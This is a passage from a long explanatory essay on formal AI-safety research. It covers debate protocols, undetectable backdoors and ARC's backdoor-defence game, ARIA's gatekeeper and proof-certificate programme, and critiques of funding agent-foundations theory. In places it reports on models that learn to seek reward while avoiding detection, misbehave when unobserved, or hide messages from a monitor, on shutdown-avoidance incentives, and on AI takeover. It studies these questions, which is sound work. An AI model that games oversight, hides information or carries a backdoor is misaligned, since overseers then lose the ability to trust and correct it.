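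Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. The claim has ρ = 4, so if each study has at most a 2% chance of being mistaken, the claim has at most an 8% chance. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to undermine it. Many mathematical proofs have this form. When Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

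Stability also affects how much training is needed. With ten subclaims at each of six levels, developers using the older protocol might run a million debates before Bob caught one obfuscated lie. If ρ is 2, the new protocol gives a useful signal after roughly 2⁶ = 64 debates. But the amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her argument into only a few subclaims at a time.

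The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Three complexity theorists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and became co-authors. The proof shows that a good strategy exists for Bob by describing a procedure that would produce one, but nobody can run the procedure because it needs the true answers at every step.

### New theorems and tests on models

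Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counting how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. They treat a computation as a circuit of simple gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that she got wrong. The judge reads the address and the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the address takes 20 bits and the values take 3, for a total of 23. For 10^18 gates, the total is 63. The result covers everything that debate can settle, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

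*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) returns to obfuscation and gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems as the 2025 prover-estimator protocol. Its guarantee holds in the worst case, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average and requires Alice to commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his.

Other theorists have looked at privacy. A developer might want an AI system to convince an overseer that an answer is correct without revealing the evidence, which could be confidential. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves an impossibility result for debates designed to do this when computations depend on a black box. It also shows that a debate in which the honest opponent is efficient can be converted into a one-prover protocol with the same guarantees.

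The experiments are encouraging but mostly test something simpler than the theorems describe. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated in ordinary language and quoted evidence, and judges gave probabilities so that they could show when they were still unsure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up this study and two later ones that used language models. Judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

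*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive results come from experiments in which the judge can't see material the debaters can. These experiments test whether debaters can pass on hidden facts, which is easier than helping a judge follow reasoning beyond its ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to the intended use because it uses debates to decide how to reward a model stronger than the judge. But it distinguishes its protocol from the theoretical ones, including prover-estimator debate.

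Irving says that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy falls after a couple of turns. People can keep up a debate for hours, and he expects a superintelligent model to do so too. Today's experiments therefore can't show what happens in the long debates that the theorems describe. He also told 80,000 Hours that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments. This is consistent with the prover-estimator paper, which he co-authored, because its protocol helps only with stable arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions have them.

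### What cryptographers have ruled out

Cryptographers also prove limits on what a checker can do. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent interactive proofs in the 1980s, co-wrote two papers that prove such limits for AI. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can give it a secret trigger for different behaviour, called a backdoor, that no efficient test will detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves, also under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient outside filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

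ARC asked when a defence against backdoors is possible. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues describe a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a clean function, receives a randomly chosen input called the trigger, and must produce a second function that gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the clean function on nearly all inputs. The defender then sees either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which. ARC calls a class of functions defendable if the defender can usually succeed.

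One defence is to learn the function again from examples and check whether the new copy agrees with the original on the suspicious input. Suppose the altered function differs from the clean one on at most one input in a million.

1. The defender runs the function on 1,000 random inputs. The chance that any of them reveals a difference is at most 0.1%, so the defender has almost certainly collected the clean function's outputs.
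2. A learning algorithm builds a copy from these examples. Suppose it would match the clean function on 99% of random inputs.
3. The trigger is also a random input, so the copy gives the clean output there about 99% of the time. The altered function gives a different output, which exposes the backdoor.
4. On a clean function the defender raises a false alarm about 1% of the time.

Functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples are therefore efficiently defendable. The converse is false. ARC's example is decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. No efficient method is known for learning large decision trees from random examples, but a defender who can read the tree only has to check whether the input lands on a branch that very few inputs reach. For general programs, ARC proves that no efficient defence exists if cryptographers are right that someone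 can scramble a program beyond analysis.

The result gives some support to ARC's main agenda, because it shows that reading a function's structure can sometimes expose a trigger with less computation than relearning the function. But the defence works only because the attacker can't choose the trigger. A misaligned model might misbehave only when its input suggests that nobody is watching, and such an input could be very different from the ones the defender practised on.

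### From worst cases to trained systems

Sceptics can accept all these theorems and still doubt that they apply to a trained model. The negative results show that someone with the right expertise could build a model that defeats every efficient test. Developers don't train models that way, and ordinary training may never produce such a model. The positive results show that honest play wins, but not that training will find it. Resolution, where Irving is now a research leader, concedes that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist but practical training can't reach them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that learning should be at the centre of the theory.

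The theorems also treat human judgement as a black box that may be uncertain but whose answers define what is correct. Real judges, however, make systematic mistakes, and a debater could learn to steer every argument towards a question that people reliably get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with the possibility that debaters will hide information in their subclaims.

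Defenders reply that training is a search for weaknesses in the judge. Irving gives the example of a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength. It learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. A model trained for long enough against a faulty judge will probably find the faults, so a theorist who assumes an opponent that exploits every weakness may be describing the end of training fairly well. Obfuscated arguments also arose among human debaters before anyone had a theory of them, which suggests such failures don't require a cryptographer's skill.

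Irving adds that nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system yet, but theorists can write down a simplified model of one and ask which oversight methods would work. He says they can't yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any of the methods in use would keep working as models improve.

Theorems give stronger grounds for rejecting a protocol than for certifying one. If a protocol fails even with a perfect judge, developers have good reason to distrust it or to check whether it fails the same way in practice. If it succeeds, they still have to show that the theorem's assumptions hold.

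The prover-estimator theorem offers one way to check. If Alice's average reward stays above a known threshold when Bob is playing well, she must be answering most questions correctly, so developers could monitor her reward during training. But a poorly trained Bob would also let a dishonest Alice score highly, and developers can't tell from her reward alone which case they are in.

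## The case for verified AI: category theory and formal methods at ARIA

Debate relies on human judges to decide whether an answer is acceptable. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who ran a research programme at ARIA, wants people to write down beforehand what an AI system may do. The system could then act only after a computer had checked a proof that the action complies. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this guaranteed safe AI. The paper's 17 authors include the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. They require three components:

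- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, engineers could prove that a controller never opens a valve more than halfway, but not that the tank downstream never overflows.

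Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of dangerous AI should have to provide evidence of safety at least as strong as society demands for aircraft and nuclear plants. They note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that engineers with better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. It submits each proposed action with a certificate, and a program called a gatekeeper lets the action through only if the certificate is valid. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a checker for formal proofs can be a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to inspect. This approach avoids having to explain the network, which is the task ARC set itself.

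### A certificate with a stated probability

Suppose an electrical transformer is 5 degrees above its normal temperature and will fail at 20 degrees above. In the world model, the temperature under the proposed controller rises by one degree each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by one degree with probability 2/3. The emergency ends when the temperature returns to normal. The specification allows at most one failure in 10,000 such emergencies.

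The certificate is a formula that gives each temperature a danger score. At x degrees above normal, the score is 2^(x−20).

1. The score is never negative, and it equals 1 at the point of failure.
2. If the score is V now, next minute it will be 2V with probability 1/3 and V/2 with probability 2/3. The average is 2V/3 + V/3 = V, so the score does not rise on average.
3. The starting score is 2^(−15), so the average score at the end of the emergency cannot be higher than that.
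4. If the transformer fails with probability p, failures contribute p × 1 to this average. So p is at most 2^(−15), or about one in 33,000.

The gatekeeper only has to check steps 1 and 2. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. When the system is too complicated for anyone to write the score by hand, researchers can train a neural network to produce it.

The certificate also works if the chance of a rise is unknown or changes from minute to minute, provided it never exceeds 1/3, because a lower chance only reduces the average in step 2. Guaranteed safe AI handles deep uncertainty this way. The world model allows a set of possibilities, as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis does, and the proof must cover all of them. But if the chance of a rise is really 0.4, the world model is wrong, and the transformer will fail in about one emergency in 500 even though the proof is correct.

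Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as providing strong guarantees. Standard tests and automated searches for failures rank lower. At level 8, engineers know how much their testing has left uncovered. At level 9, they have a proven limit on the probability of failure. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to follow.

### Why ARIA hired category theorists

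To verify something as large as a power grid, engineers have to join proofs about its parts. Suppose they have two guarantees:

- If a regulator's input is between 200 and 260 volts, its output is between 11 and 13 volts.
- If a pump's supply is between 10 and 14 volts, it turns at 900 to 1,100 revolutions a minute.

When the regulator feeds the pump and the mains supply is between 200 and 260 volts, the regulator's output lies within the range the pump needs, so the pump turns at 900 to 1,100 revolutions a minute. Nobody has to analyse the two devices together to establish this. If the regulator's output were guaranteed only to lie between 9 and 13 volts, the pump's speed would no longer be guaranteed. If each guarantee fails with a probability of at most one in 1,000, the joint guarantee fails with a probability of at most two in 1,000.

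Guarantees are harder to combine when the devices form a loop. Suppose the pump also cools the regulator, so that each device's guarantee assumes the other is working. Engineers can avoid a circular argument by reasoning one second at a time. If both devices start in their safe ranges, and each stays safe for the next second whenever both are safe now, then both stay safe indefinitely.

The parts of a grid also need different mathematical languages, such as differential equations for the voltages, probabilities for the weather and a list of discrete states for the circuit breakers. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, wants a common language in which engineers and AI agents can combine them. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), she argues that building the tools around any single existing language would limit the tools' uses too early.

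Category theory could supply the common language. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining one arrow to the next. The objects might be types of signal and the arrows components, so that joining two arrows means plugging one component into another. Circuit diagrams and the structure of computer programs both fit this pattern. Category theorists call a translation F between two categories a functor if, among other things, it respects joining:

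F(f, then g) = F(f), then F(g).

Engineers then get the same result whether they join two components before or after translating them. A guarantee they build from the translated parts therefore applies to the translated whole.

Safety proofs can often use a weaker condition, in which the simplified model allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. An engineer might describe the transformer only as "cool", "warm" or "hot". This description is sound if the model allows "cool" to become "warm" whenever the real transformer can go from a cool temperature to a warm one.

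Engineers already combine different kinds of model without category theory, and Ammann describes using it as a bet. Her most ambitious goal is something like Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind modern databases, but for uncertain knowledge. AI agents would be its main users.

### The programme as ARIA planned it

ARIA backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) promised to demonstrate AI improving both the performance and the robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA wanted a use that would be worth billions of pounds at full deployment. Beyond that, Dalrymple hoped for a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

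The work had three technical areas: tooling, machine learning and applications. Within tooling, ARIA funded 22 theory projects, listed on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. At least nine have titles that refer to category theory or its methods, including those led by David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK, Sam Staton at Oxford and the independent researcher Matteo Capucci. Others cover probability, programming languages and certificates for neural networks. Vanessa Kosoy leads one on learning theory.

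ARIA asked the theorists for a single dissertation-length document defining the languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. The document had to specify which expressions are legal, what each one means, and how users can combine and revise them.

ARIA set aside £14.2 million for other teams to turn these definitions into software and design ways for people to work with it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Six more teams, from fields such as economics and law, took on social questions, including how specifications can reflect society's values. ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million for the machine learning. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA had also chosen nine teams for applications by April 2025.

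### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award while the competition was still running. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected every applicant. AI companies had progressed faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling.

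It then dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. The original plan had depended on companies not making high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI, which is considerably less ambitious than controlling how the most powerful systems are deployed.

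By the end of April 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical advisor after almost three years in charge, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The programme page that announces the projects still describes Ammann's appointment but doesn't list her on the team or explain why.

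The results that ARIA describes there are mostly preparatory. HASH, a start-up, leads a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to test them. In May 2026 Ammann still described defining the common languages as a goal of the programme. By then Capucci and Myers had posted a paper on joining proofs of stability, using reasoning like that in the pump example. None of this is the demonstration that ARIA promised in 2024, although the programme has more than a year left.

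### Are the numbers good enough?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made a stronger claim than the 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote. It called provable compliance with human requirements the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, worried in 2024 that such proof-based proposals would fail for quantitative reasons. A method can be sound in principle and still require a model too accurate, or a proof too large, for anyone to produce.

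A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows roughly how accurate the world model must be. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that engineers have proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps in a day, so engineers need ε to be about one in 8.6 million to be 99% sure of one safe day. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is only about 0.02%.

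Engineers can make the model more cautious, but then its predictions may become too vague. Suppose they can prove only that some quantity grows by at most 10% per step. If it starts at 10, the upper bound after 50 steps is 10 × 1.1^50, or about 1,170. That bound is correct, but it may be far too high to rule out an accident. ARC gave up on proofs about large networks for much the same reason.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that guarantees covering only a short time can be enough if the system has a safe fallback. Suppose a powerful, unverified controller is flying a drone towards a wall, and a simple, verified controller can always stop the drone within 10 metres. The drone moves at most 3 metres per step. A monitor leaves the powerful controller in charge only while the drone is at least 13 metres from the wall, so the simple controller still has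 room to stop after any step, and engineers do not have to predict what the powerful controller will do.

This deals with the problem of long time horizons, and it works well for drones. But it requires a fallback that is always available, and many harmful actions have none, such as sending a manipulative message, which nobody can take back once someone has read it.

### People and viruses

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself be a general AI system. They suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them. Choosing the set is difficult. No car can pass a pedestrian at normal speed and be safe against every movement the pedestrian could physically make. The car can proceed if the model assumes that pedestrians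 never step into the road without looking, but some pedestrians do.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That isn't enough, because the AI's knowledge might exist only in weights that nobody can read, and a gatekeeper needs a model that people can check. A commenter in the discussion thread on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expects that building a readable model as predictive as the AI itself would be totally unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour.

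They also reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and like Kosoy, they would rather state those assumptions. A monitor can then check them while the system runs, though they may still be false.

Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots and for any problem that depends on what particular individuals do, but she also wants to use it on systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. One critic asked how anyone could write a specification against such exploitation. Part of her answer is to limit what the system can communicate. If the gatekeeper requires a proof that a solution is correct and the only one possible, the system can either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, its choice could convey about ten bits, perhaps as a hidden message. The restriction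 suits problems with a single answer, but most work that people want from an AI system does not have one.

Biology raises similar difficulties. Critics of provably safe DNA synthesis say that nobody can predict whether a new virus is dangerous without simulating an entire human body. Ammann thinks that, because a virus has to enter human cells, it would be enough to check whether any of its proteins can interact with a protein on the cell surface in a way that lets it in. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss a DNA sequence that codes for a poison rather than a virus. Ammann also admits that the full system she has in mind is beyond present capabilities.

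Steve Omohundro's version, which he describes in the comments on Ammann's response, needs far less biology. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and engineers would only have to prove that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. The board could still make a mistake, but the proof would be about a machine people designed, which is much easier to model than a human body.

### Where proof already works

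These objections mostly don't apply to software, because the program's code and the rules of its programming language supply most of the world model. The US defence research agency DARPA showed this with its HACMS programme. Formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew. Guarantees about software still depend on the hardware, and attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying chips.

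The main obstacle has been labour, since the effort needed for proofs has risen steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this and cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line scientific program, work that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The experiment is evidence that AI can write software quickly, which makes verification more urgent. The cybersecurity projects are meant to test whether AI can also verify software that quickly, which the experiment does not show.

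Controllers for aircraft and other machines are also good candidates when engineers understand the physics and can provide a fallback. Power grids and supply chains involve people, but mostly in large numbers, which makes their total demand easier to predict than any one household's. If a million households act independently and each draws 1 kilowatt, give or take 1 kilowatt, their total varies by only about 0.1%. The model also has to allow for times when households act together, such as when many boil kettles at half-time in a cup final.

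Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, thinks supporters rely too much on such cases. In his reply to Ammann, he complains that they cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show that it is important. He also called the agenda "vaporware". Another commenter thought this unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would test it. His first complaint is harder to answer, and ARIA's later turn to cybersecurity partly supports it. He regards better software security as valuable but not really an AI safety agenda. Others replied that it would help prevent the theft of powerful models and help developers contain AI systems they do not trust.

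The revised programme also depends on progress in alignment. Ammann plans for AI agents to write most of the models and proofs, and she acknowledges that their usefulness will depend on how aligned and reliable they are. A proof checker would reject a false proof from a misaligned agent, but it would not detect an error in the agent's world model, such as putting the transformer's chance of heating up at 1/3 when it was really 0.4.

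## The case against putting formal talent here

Someone can accept every theorem in these programmes and still think a gifted mathematician should work on something else. Some of the best-informed sceptics once did this research or helped fund it. They argue that theory has rarely changed the systems people build, that too little time remains, that the hard part isn't mathematical, and that slowing AI down would do more good.

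### Theory that engineers have not used

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says, as a criticism, that many alignment researchers do "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". Daniel Dewey made the case in detail in 2017, when he led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. He was criticizing MIRI's research on agent foundations, though he accepted much of the reasoning behind it. He agreed that AIXI and similar theories are unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI system they can't describe well enough to trust. But he couldn't find any case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped someone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. At most, he found two accomplished machine-learning researchers who said AIXI was a useful source of inspiration.

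Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes double Q-learning as an example of research that one of its advisers would have preferred. Q-learning is a standard way for a program to learn how much each action is worth, but it tends to overestimate those values. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, but each estimate is typically off by about 1. The program uses the highest of the ten estimates, which averages about 1.5. Double Q-learning keeps two separate sets of estimates, picks an action with one and reads its value from the other, so the average error here falls to 0. This fix improved the performance of modern systems that learn from reward. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, agreed that such research was worthwhile but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

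Dewey preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps people had endorsed. He was about 75% confident that this research was more promising than MIRI's. He gave MIRI's research a 10% chance of significantly helping anyone build aligned AI, assuming it reached maturity and a reasonable amount of other alignment work also went ahead.

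Unlike logical induction, training on human feedback has since become routine for language models, but it has not solved the alignment problem. Paul Christiano, whose writing Dewey drew on, says in *Returning to ARC* that today's systems are not aligned with human intent. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but the model may learn to seek reward while avoiding detection. Dewey had also expected that if deeper theory was needed, failures in early systems would probably show it. Christiano would not count on that now. He thinks a model that hacks into a company to get reward could become one that tries to take over a government without any conceptually surprising change.

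*Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* goes further, claiming that nobody can have good reasons to expect a very capable system to pursue the right goal without solving agent foundations or otherwise understanding minds well enough. Soares answered Dewey with an example from the 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C marked the end of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Attackers still exploit the resulting errors. He expects similar small choices, made early, to leave AI systems extremely hard to align. But C's designers could have stored the length without any new theory, so the example mainly supports taking care early.

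David Manheim, who published a defence of mathematical safety work in 2023, claims that it has had a less direct influence. He points out that many experimental researchers now study problems that theorists identified years earlier. Open Philanthropy's advisers also credited MIRI with identifying a problem early, since it had written about aligning an AI system's values as early as 2001. But identifying that problem took little formal mathematics, so it is weak evidence for hiring mathematicians.

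### What the reviewers judged

Dewey's critique followed a 2016 review that Open Philanthropy ran to decide how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, favoring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student assessed how new, difficult and sound the work was. Four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, also considered whether it would reduce the risks from AI. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, and the advisers and grant staff then met for a day.

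Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential compared with other research the funder might support. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000, which was still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI 2016).

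The best-received paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about a program that must trust its successor. They wrote software for a proof assistant that supports a chain of n successors, where each additional successor requires a stronger assumption about the existence of enormous infinite sets. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

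A paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements did less well. Its algorithm takes doubly exponential time. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, a computer running a billion steps a second would take about four seconds for n = 5 and nearly 600 years for n = 6. One reviewer suspected that there was no general way to tell how close an early answer was to the final one. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that earlier ideal methods were not computable at all, so even this algorithm was progress.

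He agreed that the paper wasn't compelling alone, and said the same of a companion paper on learning from patterns such as the frequency of digits in π. MIRI was interested in the mismatch between the simplest methods for respecting logic and the simplest methods for learning patterns. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, the fifth result in the review. It was unpublished and confidential at the time, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, and the outside academics judged the two preliminary papers without seeing it.

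Soares had also sent Open Philanthropy his predictions beforehand. He gave each of the four papers an 8% to 25% chance of a "good" rating from an outside reviewer. Both MIRI and its critics therefore expected lukewarm reviews, so the reviews are poor evidence for deciding between them. Some of his forecasts missed. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance, and he expected no serious technical flaws, but a reviewer of the companion paper found gaps in its main proof. MIRI then posted clarifications.

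Open Philanthropy became more favourable a year later. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports a "very positive" review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding and who was interested in AI safety. The funder had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic. It now saw a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, and it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, though the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. Part of the increase was unrelated to the research. Open Philanthropy had by then made other grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

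Reviewers like these can check a proof and say how hard it would be to reproduce. They are much less qualified to judge whether a result will matter for future AI, because that depends on how future AI works. Dewey counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers supported its agenda, but he also described a case where this kind of test would mislead. The few philosophers he knew who had seriously evaluated MIRI's decision theory thought it was a significant advance, yet hardly anyone else in philosophy had taken it up. The 2016 review also covered only one of the five formal programmes, although one of the papers was an early draft by Vanessa Kosoy, which received very mixed reviews.

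### Too little time

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers also strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that period has passed, and the leading systems are still built with deep learning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had reached a bleaker view by 2021. When asked in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could, he first answered that he didn't know. He called the situation "incredibly grim", saw no way to fix it through hard work alone, and was unsure what alignment research to try himself.

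In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists usually do. Neural networks relied for decades on an S-shaped function called a sigmoid before researchers adopted the simpler ReLU. He expects alignment to have simple, robust solutions too, but he thinks people will have to make their first critical attempt with the equivalent of sigmoids.

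More researchers could make up for some of the lost time if they can work in parallel. Suppose a theory needs 200 researcher-years of work. If the work divides evenly among them, 200 people could finish it in a year. If it consists of ten discoveries that each take two years and depend on the one before, it will take 20 years no matter how many people join. Much of agent foundations looks closer to the second case, because researchers are still searching for the right definitions.

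Manheim calls Yudkowsky's conclusion premature. He argues that nobody knows how much time is left and that a short deadline lowers the chances of every approach. He also thinks regulation, limited deployment and human oversight might keep AI that roughly matches people under control for a decade or two, though he doesn't expect them to work on superintelligence. Theorists could use that time, but so long an interval is harder to count on in 2026, when Christiano thinks AI able to overthrow the government could be a year away.

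Christiano's response to short deadlines is the backup plan he is pursuing at ARC. He sorts most current alignment research into three kinds, and thinks each could fail as a whole:

- Researchers who try to shape what models learn could all fail if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up.
- Monitoring and control stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.
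- Tests may detect misalignment without providing a way to fix it.

Adding people to these efforts would not protect against such a failure. Christiano thinks researchers can plan for it because AI has been predictable enough in broad terms. In 2016 he described what he expected transformative AI to look like, and he thinks that description fits AI in 2026 well.

Christiano also makes one of the main arguments against a project like ARC himself. He thinks existing methods could probably work in principle all the way to superhuman AI, but that AI might still take over because developers apply them badly. If so, another person improving the methods in use would be more valuable than another theorist. He wants most alignment research to aim at scientific understanding, with only "a bit of effort" going into fundamentally new methods. His argument therefore supports a small group of theorists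 much better than a general move by mathematicians into the field.

### Skill at the wrong thing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, doubts that mathematical ability is what the work needs. MIRI used to tell people that alignment was more a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and in 2026 Benson-Tilsen added that it is more a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one. He thinks researchers have to make progress while living with unresolved questions for years and treating even their central ideas as provisional. In his experience, pointing people at the important parts of the problem doesn't work. He roughly estimates that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution.

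Yudkowsky had said something similar before the 2016 reviews, in an email that Soares published. An AI system with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to make such a system indifferent to its off switch. The proposal failed, but Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress because it turned a vague worry into a problem that others could see was unsolved. He expected techniques that work in real AI to have a core that takes three paragraphs to explain and makes reviewers think, "Oh I could have thought of that." To him, a difficult proof was a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, the outside reviewers were looking for the wrong quality when they asked how hard the results were, and anyone who recruits people for their record of proving hard theorems is making the same mistake.

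But mathematicians also create concepts. Benson-Tilsen's own examples of the right temperament are Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze, both famous for rebuilding the foundations of their subjects. "Logical Induction" introduces a new definition of good reasoning, and proofs were needed to find out whether anything could satisfy it. The objection is therefore stronger against recruiting mathematicians in general than against recruiting the few who work on foundations.

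Manheim also questions what the others would do instead. He doesn't think they are equally good at experiments on neural networks, though he concedes that if they were, their skills might be better used there.

### Slowing AI down instead

Some theorists, including Gillen, would themselves put slowing AI down first. Benson-Tilsen would like mathematicians to consider research on enhancing human intelligence, which he regards as badly neglected. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* objects to any plan that needs major scientific breakthroughs very soon in a field that has not been fast or productive. AI safety has advanced more slowly than forecasters expected, and AI capabilities have advanced more quickly.

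Yudkowsky's views on delay have changed. In 2021, when someone suggested using public fear to slow AI research, he asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" By 2023 he was describing the laws he would impose if he could. He still didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, but he hoped human intelligence enhancement might work in the time gained.

Mathematicians may have influence over their colleagues that outsiders lack. One academic mathematician reported in 2026 that top colleagues were leaving for AI companies without having considered whether AI might cause human extinction. The mathematician had persuaded about 20 acquaintances to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, and thought it would be much easier to talk academics out of joining those companies than to direct them into alignment research. These conversations relied on trust, and the mathematician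 expected them to work less well with strangers.

Christiano agrees that extra time would help a great deal, but he doesn't think it would make a backup plan unnecessary. He thinks a delay of even four years is less likely than not, no matter how dramatic the evidence of danger is. AI assistants would speed up research during a delay, but they might still produce work that only looks good.

Manheim adds that formal research is among the safety work least likely to make AI more capable. One reader of his defence was less sure and had kept several ideas private for over a year, because work on how an agent should plan might also help someone build a better planner.

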